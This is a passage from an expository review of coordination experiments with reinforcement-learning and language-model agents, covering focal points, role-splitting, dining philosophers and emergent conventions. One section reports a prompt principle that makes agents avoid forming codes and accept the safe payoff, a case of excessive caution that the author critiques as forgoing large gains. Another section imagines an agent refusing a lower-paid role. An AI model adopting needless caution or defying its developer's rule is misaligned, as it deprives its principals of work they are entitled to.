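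Lerer and Peysakhovich let the newcomer train in simulation as usual, but added a reward for matching a small record of what the real group had done. Its training objective was, in effect,

average reward + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the recorded situations s and the actions a that group members took in them, and λ sets how much the record counts. Twenty observations, two from each driver, were enough for the newcomer to learn the right side of the road. They were far too few for it to learn to drive by imitation alone. Simulation taught it to drive, and the record only had to show which of two workable conventions the group was using.

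In the game with three landmarks, a new speaker could learn the group's code by imitation alone because it only had to match each landmark to a symbol. A new listener, which also had to find its way to the landmark, failed badly with imitation alone but did well with the combined method.

The third game was a stag hunt, in which two agents could each collect plants worth 1 or catch a stag together for 5 each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play didn't learn to hunt together in any run, because an agent gains nothing by hunting until its partner hunts too. After seeing a moderate number of moves by agents that did hunt, newcomers often learned to join them. The newcomers earned more than pairs of agents that had trained together without seeing those moves.

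All of this assumes that the group has already settled on a convention and that the newcomer will adopt it. If two groups with opposite habits merged and each learned from records of the other, they could swap sides and keep colliding.

### What small games can establish

Small games can show that something is possible or that an explanation is wrong. One experiment with scrambled messages showed that messages can predict actions without helping anyone coordinate. The cat-and-dog game with a high penalty for the barrier showed that rewarding randomness can prevent agents from learning the best strategy for playing with strangers, and the results in Yokai suggest that the same problem occurs in a much larger game.

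These experiments are poor guides to how often agents will coordinate in practice. In nearly all of the games, both agents received exactly the same reward. A ten-cent difference in rewards was enough to upset coordination between people, so these results are weak evidence about agents that act for different principals. The "strangers" also had a lot in common. Forkel and colleagues' agents came from separate training runs, but usually with the same code and the same reward for randomness. Agents trained with different rewards for randomness were compatible only when both rewards were high and fairly close in size.

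The options in these games also have unusually little meaning of their own. An agent trained by reinforcement learning starts with no associations for a lamp being on or off, so the lamp can gain meaning only from the payoffs and the history of play. Language models bring associations from their training text, which is why Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave them the cat-and-dog game in words.

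## Experiments with language models: can they pick the same option?

In the cat-and-dog game, Alice and Bob gain 10 points if Bob guesses Alice's animal correctly and lose 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can remove the barrier for a penalty of 5 points, which lets Bob see the animal, or signal with the lamp without a penalty. If two language models learned the same associations from their training text, they could use the lamp as a code the first time they played together.

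Whether Alice should risk this depends on the probability p that Bob reads the lamp as she does. If he guesses, signalling is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points on average. Removing the barrier is worth 5, as long as Bob can name an animal he is looking at. Signalling pays only if 20p − 10 is more than 5, so p has to be above 0.75. If Alice has no idea which code Bob uses, p is 0.5 and signalling is worth nothing.

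### Codes that seemed natural

Hayler and colleagues gave language models the rules in words and asked them to choose moves that would work with an independently developed partner. When different models played each other, they scored well below the safe 5 points.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro was Alice and GPT-5.2 was Bob. Gemini noted in its reasoning that neither code was better, but used a lit lamp for "cat" because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 took the lit lamp as a warning and guessed "dog", so each model had treated its own arbitrary code as the natural one.

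Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the lamp no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, made the choices with the highest expected payoff. They removed the barrier as Alice, and as Bob they declined to guess from the lamp. But they did so less often when the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", which left every payoff the same. The GPT models removed the barrier more often after that change.

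A consistent private code would be useful to a model that knew it was playing with a copy, since p would then be close to 1. Gemini 3 Pro had such a code and did well when paired with itself. To see whether other models had one, Hayler and colleagues told each model that its partner was an identical instance. GPT-5.2 then removed the barrier only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It acted as if it shared a code with its copy, but it now switched the lamp on for both cats and dogs, so Bob's guess was no better than a coin toss.

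The researchers also had GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each play nine games with copies of itself. They judged that both models failed too often in seven of the games, with failure rates ranging from 4% to 53%.

Newer models and more reasoning had mixed effects. The table shows how often three later models, playing Alice, removed the barrier at each level of reasoning the researchers allowed.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
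|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

All three did it more often with more reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol did it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Extra reasoning lowered the average score of the smaller GPT-5 mini from 3.23 to 0.86. Hayler and colleagues found that when smaller models reasoned for longer, they were more likely to imagine a shared convention and rely on it.

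### Clues in the wording

The researchers also asked five models to write programs that could play either role. In the cat-and-dog game, these programs averaged 9.75 points with the partner they came with and −0.51 with programs by other models. Many of them matched the lamp's states to the animals in order. Some listed the cat before the dog and "on" before "off", so a lit lamp meant "cat". Others numbered "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so a dark lamp meant "cat". A German description could also reverse the order of the animals, since *Hund* comes before *Katze* in the alphabet.

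Order worked much better in a small card game. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C, and the second player sees the letter before acting. Playing B is safe and earns 8. The first player can instead use A and C to show which card it holds, which earns 10 if both players use the same code. Nearly all the programs used A for card 1 and C for card 2, and they averaged 9.53 when paired with programs written by other models. A method that ignores labels, such as other-play, can earn only 8.

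In another version of the game, only the opposite code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, earns 10 every time. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet, and the average payoff with other models' programs fell to 6.48. Alphabetical order was as visible as before, but the payoffs were now a second good clue, and they favored a different code.

The same problem arose in a game with levers. One lever paid slightly more than the rest, at 1.01, and another had a big red arrow pointing at it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either rule would have let the models coordinate if all of them had followed it.

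Models did best where a hint's meaning followed from the situation. In the game Hint-Guess, one player, the hinter, shows a card from its own hand to tell a partner which of the partner's cards is the target. Suppose the partner holds a red circle and a blue square, and the hinter holds a red circle and a green triangle. If the target is the blue square, the hinter should show the green triangle, because it would have shown its red circle if the partner's red circle were the target. Four recent models from different companies each played 12 games of this kind. They gave the right hint every time, and their partners always chose the right card. In a harder version that also required comparing features, the pairs succeeded in 92% of games.

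This is the best evidence in the study that models can reason about a partner, since the green triangle looks nothing like the target. The programs did badly at the same game because they sorted the cards or counted positions instead. Newer models that can revise their code may not have this weakness. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did well with unfamiliar partners on one layout of Overcooked V2.

### Alike already, or trying to match?

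Two models can give the same answer because they learned the same habits in training, because both took the first option on the same list, or because each predicted the other's answer. You can't tell which of these happened just by counting matching answers.

The forum post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* tested five models from different companies on 75 short prompts, such as "An island", and offered each model a point for every other model that gave the identical answer. GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 points per prompt out of a possible 4. The scores imply that, on average, a pair of models matched on 43% of prompts. Grok 4 answered "Grok" when asked for an AI model, but all five wrote "7" for a number between 1 and 10 and "pond" for a minor lake.

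One commenter thought the models matched only because they shared a bias, without any of them thinking about the others. The author replied that Claude had mentioned looking for a "Schelling point" in its reasoning, a term not in the prompt. This shows that Claude recognised the task as a coordination problem, but it might have given the same answer without recognising this. The author acknowledged that the experiment lacked a baseline in which models answered the same prompts with no reward for matching.

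Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) included that baseline in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number, using twelve questions with 50 tries at each. One set of prompts asked only for an answer, and another offered a reward for matching another model. They also asked people in the United States the questions. The questions didn't list any options, so neither the models nor the people could use the order of a list to match their answers.

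| How often two answers agreed | Free choice | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% |

Agreement rose by 14 to 17 percentage points in every row when the aim was to match. On these figures, the models agree more often than people almost entirely because they were more alike to begin with.

But the prompts were not quite comparable, because only the matching prompts told models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the free-choice prompts, agreement between copies fell to 45%. In that comparison, which covered only the models that were still available, trying to match added about 28 percentage points, so it accounts for more of the agreement than the table suggests.

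Models also gave different answers when they were trying to match than when they chose freely. The share of number answers that were 1 rose from 5.8% to 78.8%, and the letter "e" went from the fifth most common choice to half of all answers. Habit alone can't explain these changes, which resemble people's shift from 7 to 1 in Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's experiment.

A few models matched less often when they tried to. Two copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 89% of the time when they chose freely, but 79% when they tried to match. Their free choices were already so similar that thinking about the partner mostly led them away from a good answer. By contrast, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model improved from 37% to 74% when it tried to match.

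Ballestero and colleagues used another language model to classify the written reasoning. When models were trying to match, the share of texts that discussed what the partner would find obvious, or which answer stood out as a unique meeting point, was 68 percentage points higher, but agreement between copies rose by only 14 points. Models evidently write about coordination more readily than they achieve it, so a sensible explanation in an agent's log is weak evidence that the agent will match its partner.

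Pairs of models that agreed more when choosing freely also tended to agree more when rewarded for matching. Agreement fell when the researchers made the output more random or gave copies of a model different human personas to play.

Telling models that they faced an identical copy raised agreement by only 1.7 points, though the same information had greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour in the cat-and-dog game. This is probably because the games differ. A model that has to name the same city as its partner should pick the most obvious one, whether the partner is a copy or just similar. In the cat-and-dog game, facing a copy can raise p above 0.75, which changes the best move.

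Models may also be poor judges of how alike they are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that models that read another model's reasoning systematically rated it as highly similar to their own. The study was mainly about cooperation problems such as the prisoner's dilemma, but if Alice made the same mistake, she would overestimate p and reach for the lamp. The models also differed widely in how they responded when told how similar their partner was.

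### The first item on the list

Agents often have to choose from a list, such as a menu of tools or a set of open tasks. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the five-option lists that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders.

The main comparison pooled seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When asked simply to pick an option, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When asked to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

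One Nottingham list consisted of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who were trying to match chose Florida, while the models nearly always took whichever option came first. That works only if both agents see the list in the same order. With three orders that each start with a different option, two runs would match only when they shared an order, about a third of the time. The normalised index would then be about 1.6, compared with 1 for random choice, so a model that ignored the content of the question would still appear to coordinate a little.

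Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the two GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an increasingly elaborate argument and ended by choosing the first item on the shuffled list. Many people chose 2000 from a list of years, but some models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number.

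Models from the same family agreed more than the mixed group did. On the Nottingham questions, the Llama models averaged 2.50 and the Qwen models 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people. With five options, 2.50 means that half of all pairs match. Much of the mixed group's lower agreement therefore came from combining families that tend to pick different options.

The researchers then added advice to the prompt. Telling models to choose the option least like the others, or to look for unique, central or extreme options, made little difference overall. A prompt about culture worked better. It told a model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham, and that it should choose what the two of them would like as people from there.

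| Score when trying to match | People | Llama | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

Models had split between two answers to a question about times of the week, but with the culture prompt they chose Saturday night almost every time, as most people had. The prompt could also mislead models. With high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B sometimes chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

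A high score among models doesn't mean they would match people. On the list of places, the advice to choose the odd one out led models to Ontario, the only Canadian option. Their index was 2.86, close to the 2.88 for people, but most people chose Florida. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from people and GPT-oss-120B in equal numbers, the index for the Nottingham questions was 0.87 lower than for people alone. The culture prompt reduced the difference to 0.49.

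### When interests partly conflict

In all these games, a match was equally good for both players. Aharon and colleagues also tested the GPT-oss models on the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players want different things. Blue and Orange each have a square on a 9 × 9 board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two squares. If they agree on a disc, the owner of that square gets its value. If they disagree, each player loses 20% of that value. For example, if both assign a disc worth 10 to Blue's square, Blue earns 10 and Orange earns nothing, but if both claim it, each loses 2.

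An obvious way to coordinate is to assign each disc to the nearer player. The table shows total payoffs when different kinds of Blue player faced the recorded choices of university students playing Orange.

| Blue player | Blue earns | Orange earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
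| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

GPT-oss did better than the students for both sides, though not quite as well as the simple distance rule. A larger model helped a great deal. With no special advice in the prompt, the students playing Orange earned 18.8 on average against the 20-billion-parameter model and 32.0 against the 120-billion one. More reasoning again made no consistent difference.

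Claiming every disc earned Blue the most, because the students often conceded discs. If both players do this, each scores −20.8. The distance rule is therefore good for the pair, but a developer who cares about only one side has a reason to abandon it. GPT-oss-120B didn't switch to claiming every disc even when its prompt told it to maximise its own payoff, and its payoff fell slightly, from 28.5 to 27.3. The experiment didn't pair language models acting for rival principals, and they might behave differently.

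### Principles that developers could share

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree in advance on a short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in every agent's prompt. Their first version told agents to avoid any move that relied on a signalling code if another code would have worked as well, or on a division of roles that the players could swap. The agents share a rule but still have no arbiter, because the text doesn't mention any particular game and no one decides between the options during play.

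With the written principle, every possible pairing of four models from different companies removed the barrier in the cat-and-dog game and earned 5 points. Worked examples from other games were much less reliable, although each pairing played only five games.

When agents play together repeatedly, they can score higher by building a code as they go than by revealing the answer every time. Suppose they play a ten-round version with levers and symbols in place of animals and a lamp. Alice shows a square for the blue lever, and Bob wrongly guesses red. They lose 10 points, but Bob now knows what the square means. If Alice keeps to the code, they gain 10 points in each of the other nine rounds and finish with 80. Revealing the answer every time earns 50.

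| Game, played with a copy | Model | Score without principle | Score with it | Failures without | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog, one round | GPT-5.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 9% | 0% |
| Cat and dog, one round | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.0 | 53% | 0% |
| Levers, ten rounds | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 16% | 0% |
| Levers, ten rounds | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 | 4% | 0% |

The principle reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But the last two rows show why a lower failure rate can be misleading. The researchers counted a ten-round game as a failure only if the score was below the safe 50, so an agent that never tried to form a code could not fail. Hayler and colleagues prefer this excessive caution to relying on codes that partners don't share. They are probably right for a single meeting, but agents that work together for hours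 would miss large gains by being so cautious.

The principle also lowered scores in the card game where nearly every program had used A for card 1 and C for card 2. It ruled out that code as arbitrary, and the average score with other models' programs dropped from 9.53 to 7.10. By Lewis's definition, every convention is arbitrary in this sense. A principle against arbitrary codes therefore needs an exception for those that partners share, but an agent often can't tell which those are.

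The researchers next had GPT-5.4 search for a better text by editing candidate principles over 20 rounds. They scored each candidate by how well programs written separately by Grok 4.1 Fast played together in two games. Under the highest-scoring text, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by a partner, and avoid those that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. This text improved on the handwritten version when Grok 4.1 Fast chose its moves directly, and brought modest gains when programs written by different models played together.

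How much it matters that every agent adopts such a text depends on the game and the agent's role. In the cat-and-dog game, if Alice follows the handwritten principle, she earns 5 points with any Bob who can name what he sees, even if he hasn't read it. If only Bob follows it, all he can do when Alice uses the lamp is decline to guess, which earns the pair half a point.

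## Experiments with language models: can they take different roles?

Two copies of a model often name the same city because they are alike, but that likeness could also make both drive on in the narrow corridor. If both choose with the same probabilities, their chance of success on a single try is at most one half, however well they reason. If copies of a model do better than that, something must distinguish them.

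### One-shot games between copies

Sinishaw and colleagues ran about 53,000 one-shot games in which each model knew that its partners ran the same model. Their score s compares the players' total payoff (a) with three totals: the best possible (O), the worst possible (W), and the total in the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike (N).

s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a ≥ N, and s = (a − N) / (N − W) if a < N

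In the narrow corridor, O is 2, W is 0, and N is 1, the average when both robots toss fair coins. A pair of robots scores −1 if both always drive on, 0 if both toss coins, and 1 if one goes and the other waits.

Each model gave a probability for every action, and the researchers calculated the average payoff. In the corridor, a score of −0.5 means that both copies give the same action a probability of about 85% and succeed a quarter of the time. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in the role-splitting games, and larger open-weight models didn't consistently beat smaller ones. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game.

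The high scores suggest that something distinguished the players, because in a two-action game like the corridor, copies with identical prompts can't average above 0 even if they randomise. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the small models' failures to the lack of a "player index to break the tie", but they write that they queried the copies "as Players 1 and 2". If each copy knew its number, a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action" would have produced a perfect score. The paper doesn't print the prompts, so the difference may have been something else, such as whose payoff came first in each cell. Either way, the frontier models probably used a difference that the small models ignored.

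The researchers also had two teams of two or three agents play each other. In a congestion game, where everyone earns less as more agents use the same resource, Gemma 4 E4B and DeepSeek-R1 14B scored about 0.5 with two actions but slightly below 0 with three. With three actions, they still scored clearly above 0 only in a game where each team needed a certain number of members to choose an action. The other small models scored below 0 in nearly every three-action game. The researchers left the two frontier models out of the team games because of cost, so we don't know whether their success with one partner extends to several.

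### A label needs a rule

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested whether a label helps. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls. They chose at the same time and couldn't exchange messages. In the splitting version, an agent took a target only if the other chose a different one, while in the matching version both had to choose the same one.

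The copies never finished the splitting version with an ordinary prompt at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give its most likely output, even when one was called "Leader" and the other "Follower". Both chose the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

The researchers then added instructions for using the label. They told each agent to work out whether a target needed one agent or both, put the targets in an order that its partner could also work out, and take the share that matched its own label. The table shows how often the copies then finished the splitting version.

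| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Labels alone had no effect, and instructions alone had almost none. Raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, helped only a little.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness can't replace a label, but their own mathematics suggests that this depends on the kind of randomness. If two agents choose among K targets with the same probabilities, they differ with probability at most 1 − 1/K. As they take the targets in pairs, K falls from 8 to 6, 4 and 2, so the chance of finishing in four steps is at most

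7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

The agents had ten steps, so they could collide six times and still finish. Two agents that rolled fair dice to choose among the remaining targets would finish about 98% of the time. The copies did far worse at temperature 1, presumably because their reasoning still led them to the same few targets. A developer who wants agents to choose at random should therefore give them a random number generator instead of raising the temperature.

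Choosing by dice would ruin the matching version, and so did showing the two agents the targets in different orders. When Yuan and colleagues did this with the ordinary prompt at temperature 0.7, the success rate rose from 41% to 92% in the splitting version but fell from 97% to 1% in the matching version. Each agent tended to take a target near the top of its own list. With the new instructions, the success rate was 99% in the splitting version and 92% in the matching version, because the agents often sorted the targets by name.

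Asking agents to predict each other raised success in the splitting version from 41% to 73% but lowered it in the matching version from 97% to 87%. The predictions were right only about 30% of the time in the splitting version, compared with more than 90% in the matching version. Hayler and colleagues' principle against arbitrary codes led to success rates of 57% and 67%, since any division of the balls between two identical agents is arbitrary.

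The instructions amount to a convention that the researchers wrote, though a more flexible one than "lowest number goes first". They worked even when only one agent had them and its partner had the ordinary prompt. That agent finished every splitting episode, but 36% of the steps produced nothing.

### Five philosophers and five forks

The dining philosophers problem, a computer science classic associated with Edsger Dijkstra, involves more agents and a worse kind of failure. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, they deadlock, each holding one fork and waiting for a neighbour to put down the other.

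In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had copies of a language model play the dining philosophers. On each turn, an agent could take the left or right fork, put down what it held, or wait. If two agents reached for the same fork, the program gave it to the lower-numbered agent. An episode counted as a deadlock if every fork was in use and no agent had two, even though an agent could still have put one down. It also counted as a deadlock if the group did not reach its target number of meals within 30 steps.

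| Agents | Deadlocks, all act at once | Deadlocks, one acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

When the models acted simultaneously, they all deadlocked more often than random play did, though GPT-5.2's difference could be due to chance because there were so few episodes. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok still ate more meals per step than random play.

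Taking turns prevents identical simultaneous moves because each agent sees what the previous one did. But it is slow, and GPT-5.2's group ate only about a quarter as many meals per step. It also didn't help Claude, which chose to wait in about 36% of its moves during the deadlocked episodes. Those episodes ran out of time without the circle of held forks forming.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, with all agents acting at once.

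| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours | 5% | 0.59 |
| Rule based on odd and even numbers | 0% | 0.73 |

One round of messages hardly helped, probably because all the agents announced their plans before hearing anyone else's. Llama 4 Maverick deadlocked in 93% of episodes with one round, compared with 77% without messages. With three rounds, the agents could revise their plans, and they followed their announced plans 76% of the time.

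The advice to sometimes wait was meant to randomise the agents' timing. It prevented deadlocks but wasted turns, which is probably why the group ate half as much as it did with three rounds of messages.

Under the numbering rule, even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left. An even and an odd neighbour then reach for the same fork first, and whoever misses it waits without one. Deadlock can't happen, because it requires everyone to hold a fork. This rule produced the most meals but divided them less evenly than any other remedy. The agents had names in every version of the experiment, so here too labels helped only when a rule made use of them.

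The success of the advice to predict the neighbours is harder to interpret, because the advice also hinted at what to do by telling agents to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once. Each of the last four remedies was also tested in only 20 episodes, so an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

Increasing the number of philosophers to ten, with no other change, lowered Gemini's deadlock rate to 10% and the rate for random moves to 0%, because deadlock requires all ten agents to hold exactly one fork at the same time.

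### Can models find the rule themselves?

In the experiments with philosophers, the researchers supplied the rules. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could discover a rule themselves. Agents in a ring of 3, 5 or 11 each had to pick one of two colours, avoiding those their neighbours were using. Because these numbers are odd, at least one pair of neighbours must clash. If all the agents start with red, each has a reason to switch to blue, and if they all switch, each has a reason to switch back.

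Each agent saw its neighbours' past colours and could write notes for its next turn. Copies of GPT-4.1 Nano made almost no progress. Copies of o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, detected the repeated switching and wrote notes such as "wait one turn before switching". This strategy would fail if all the copies waited at once, but their outputs were random enough that some waited while others switched.

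On every ring, a simple program that changed its colour with a fixed 30% probability still came closer to the best result than o3 did. Randomness was again enough when the agents could see the result and retry.

In a small additional test, GPT-5.1 proposed a rule based on labels: if all the colours kept clashing, the agent with the smallest number should switch and the others should stay. The prompts contained the agents' numbers, but nobody had suggested the rule. o3-mini had always failed on the ring of three. When the researchers copied o3's notes into its prompts, it escaped the loop in two of three trials, so a weaker model can sometimes follow a rule that it can't discover.

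### Turning a split into a match

Agents can also avoid the difficulty by asking a different question. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), two to six robots on a grid must each reach a different goal, and the team finishes when the last robot arrives. Every robot has the map and all the distances. Each robot's copy of a language model ranks the goals, and the robots exchange these rankings once.

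The rankings show which robots are competing for the same goal and where each would go if it gave way. This turns a role-splitting game into a matching game, because each copy of the model now names the robot that should get the goal instead of deciding separately whether to go for it. The copies succeed if they all name the same robot.

Suppose robots R1 and R2 both want goal G. R1 is 3 steps from G and 5 from its next choice, H, while R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If R1 gets G, the team needs 8 steps because R2 has to walk to H. If R2 gets G, the team needs only 5. The researchers added penalties for disagreement, which gives both robots these payoffs:

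| | R2 names R1 | R2 names R2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 names R1** | −8 | −10 |
| **R1 names R2** | −11 | −5 |

The two ways to agree are no longer equally good, so the robots have a reason to name R2.

Across seven models and 8,511 conflicts, the copies often agreed on the first try:

| Model | Agreed on first try |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% |
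| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% |

About four in five conflicts involved two robots, and in those, random answers would agree half the time. The copies ran at temperature 0, and their prompts differed only in which robot was answering. To agree, a model mainly had to give the same answer whichever robot it was answering for. Gemma 4 E4B could do this, although it had scored −0.88 in one-shot games where both players wanted to match but each preferred a different option. The robots shared a single payoff, so a copy gained nothing by favouring its own robot.

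If the copies disagreed, they waited a step and tried again with the candidates listed in reverse order. If they disagreed again, the simulation acted as an arbiter of last resort and drew a winner at random. The random draw was needed in 0.3% of conflicts with Gemma 4 E4B, none with Gemma 4 12B and 16.3% with Llama 3.1 8B.

A rule that always gives the goal to the lowest-numbered robot never leads to disagreement, but it ignores how far the others must then travel. With Gemma 4 E4B, teams took 14.37 steps on average under that rule and 13.74 when copies of the model chose. The best possible average was 13.17. The experiment shows that copies of a language model can agree by reasoning about distances, but the task didn't require a language model. Every robot knew all the distances, so Sinishaw and colleagues could have given each one the same short program to compute the best assignment.

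### Do different roles lead to success?

Agents may take different roles and still not divide the work well. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

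In Riedl's example, the target is 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60. Agents that all change their guesses together will keep switching between these totals forever. They can reach 55 if five guess 5 and five guess 6, but an agent can't tell from the feedback which number it should guess.

Riedl ran 200 groups with a plain prompt and 200 in which each agent had a persona with its own background and personality. Another 200 had personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess. The personas led more groups to develop lasting differences between members, such as some regularly guessing higher than others. The added instruction increased this further and made the members' guesses better aligned with the group's goal. But the three conditions didn't differ significantly in how often groups found the target.

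Riedl then ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Every model did better with personas than with the plain prompt. Adding the instruction to think about the others lowered success for three of the four models. Riedl never gave that instruction without personas, so the experiment can't show how it would affect agents that are otherwise identical. For GPT-4.1 groups, the choice of personas made no detectable difference to success, which suggests that the personas served mainly as labels.

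Qwen3 sometimes detected that the group was going back and forth, but got stuck reconsidering what the others might do and never settled on a guess. Riedl reduced the problem by telling the model to repeat its last guess if it had reconsidered more than once.

### What each remedy has to supply

These experiments use four kinds of remedy, which place different demands on the developer and the agents.

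| Remedy | What somebody must supply | What the agents must do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | a different name or number for each agent | apply the same rule to the labels | one agent may always get the better role |
| Randomness | a separate source of random numbers for each agent | notice a clash and try again | clashes waste turns |
| Order of moves | a schedule, or a system that handles one request at a time | look at earlier moves and respond | slower, and no help if everyone waits |
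| Message | a channel, and something that makes the messages differ | apply the same rule to the messages | identical messages change nothing |

A lock file belongs in the third row, because the operating system puts the agents' requests in order.

Two agents can split roles with one message if only one of them sends it. If one says "I'll take the first bug", the other can take the second. But if both send that message at the same time, they are no better off, and deciding who speaks first is another role-splitting problem.

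Identical agents can use randomness to take different roles. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method that other researchers published in 2005. Each agent draws a random string of bits and shares it with the others in a single round of messages. The agents then take roles according to a fixed ordering of the strings. With 20 random bits each, two agents draw the same string about once in a million tries. Among ten agents, at least two draw the same string about once in 23,000 tries.

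The random strings have to be private. Zhang (2026) points out in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* that a shared random value doesn't separate identical agents, because they all see the same value. The two radios could share a channel by watching one coin only because one responded to heads and the other to tails. Private values can still coincide, so the agents also need a way to find out whether theirs match.

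A developer who starts all the agents can number them and write a rule for using the numbers, which requires no extra model calls. In most of these experiments, the agents worked for a common goal and had no reason to dispute such a rule. An agent acting for a different principal might refuse to be the Follower if that role had a lower payoff. If two developers give their agents the same number, the agents can still take different roles by drawing random numbers, as long as they can tell when they have clashed.

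## Experiments with language models: do groups develop conventions?

The philosophers' rule about odd and even numbers worked because researchers wrote it. A group might develop its own rule if its members played many games in pairs and remembered the results, as people did when Centola and Baronchelli asked them to name a face. Several teams have run similar experiments with language models.

### Ten letters and no leader

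Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, put 24 copies of one model in a group. The software repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Before each choice, the prompt listed the agent's last five games, with both players' letters and the points. It gave the agent the goal of maximising its own points and didn't mention a group. The letters appeared in a new random order each time, so agents couldn't coordinate by picking the first one.

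The researchers queried the models directly for every choice. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Groups of agents using each model settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups had done so by round 15. A round contains enough games for each agent to play at least once on average. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, in about the same number of rounds.

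When the agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, A was a focal point: nearly all of them started with it, and the group stayed with it. When they had only ten letters to choose from, not including A, most early games failed, and several letters were about equally popular before one took over. The second result is much better evidence that playing in pairs can produce a convention.

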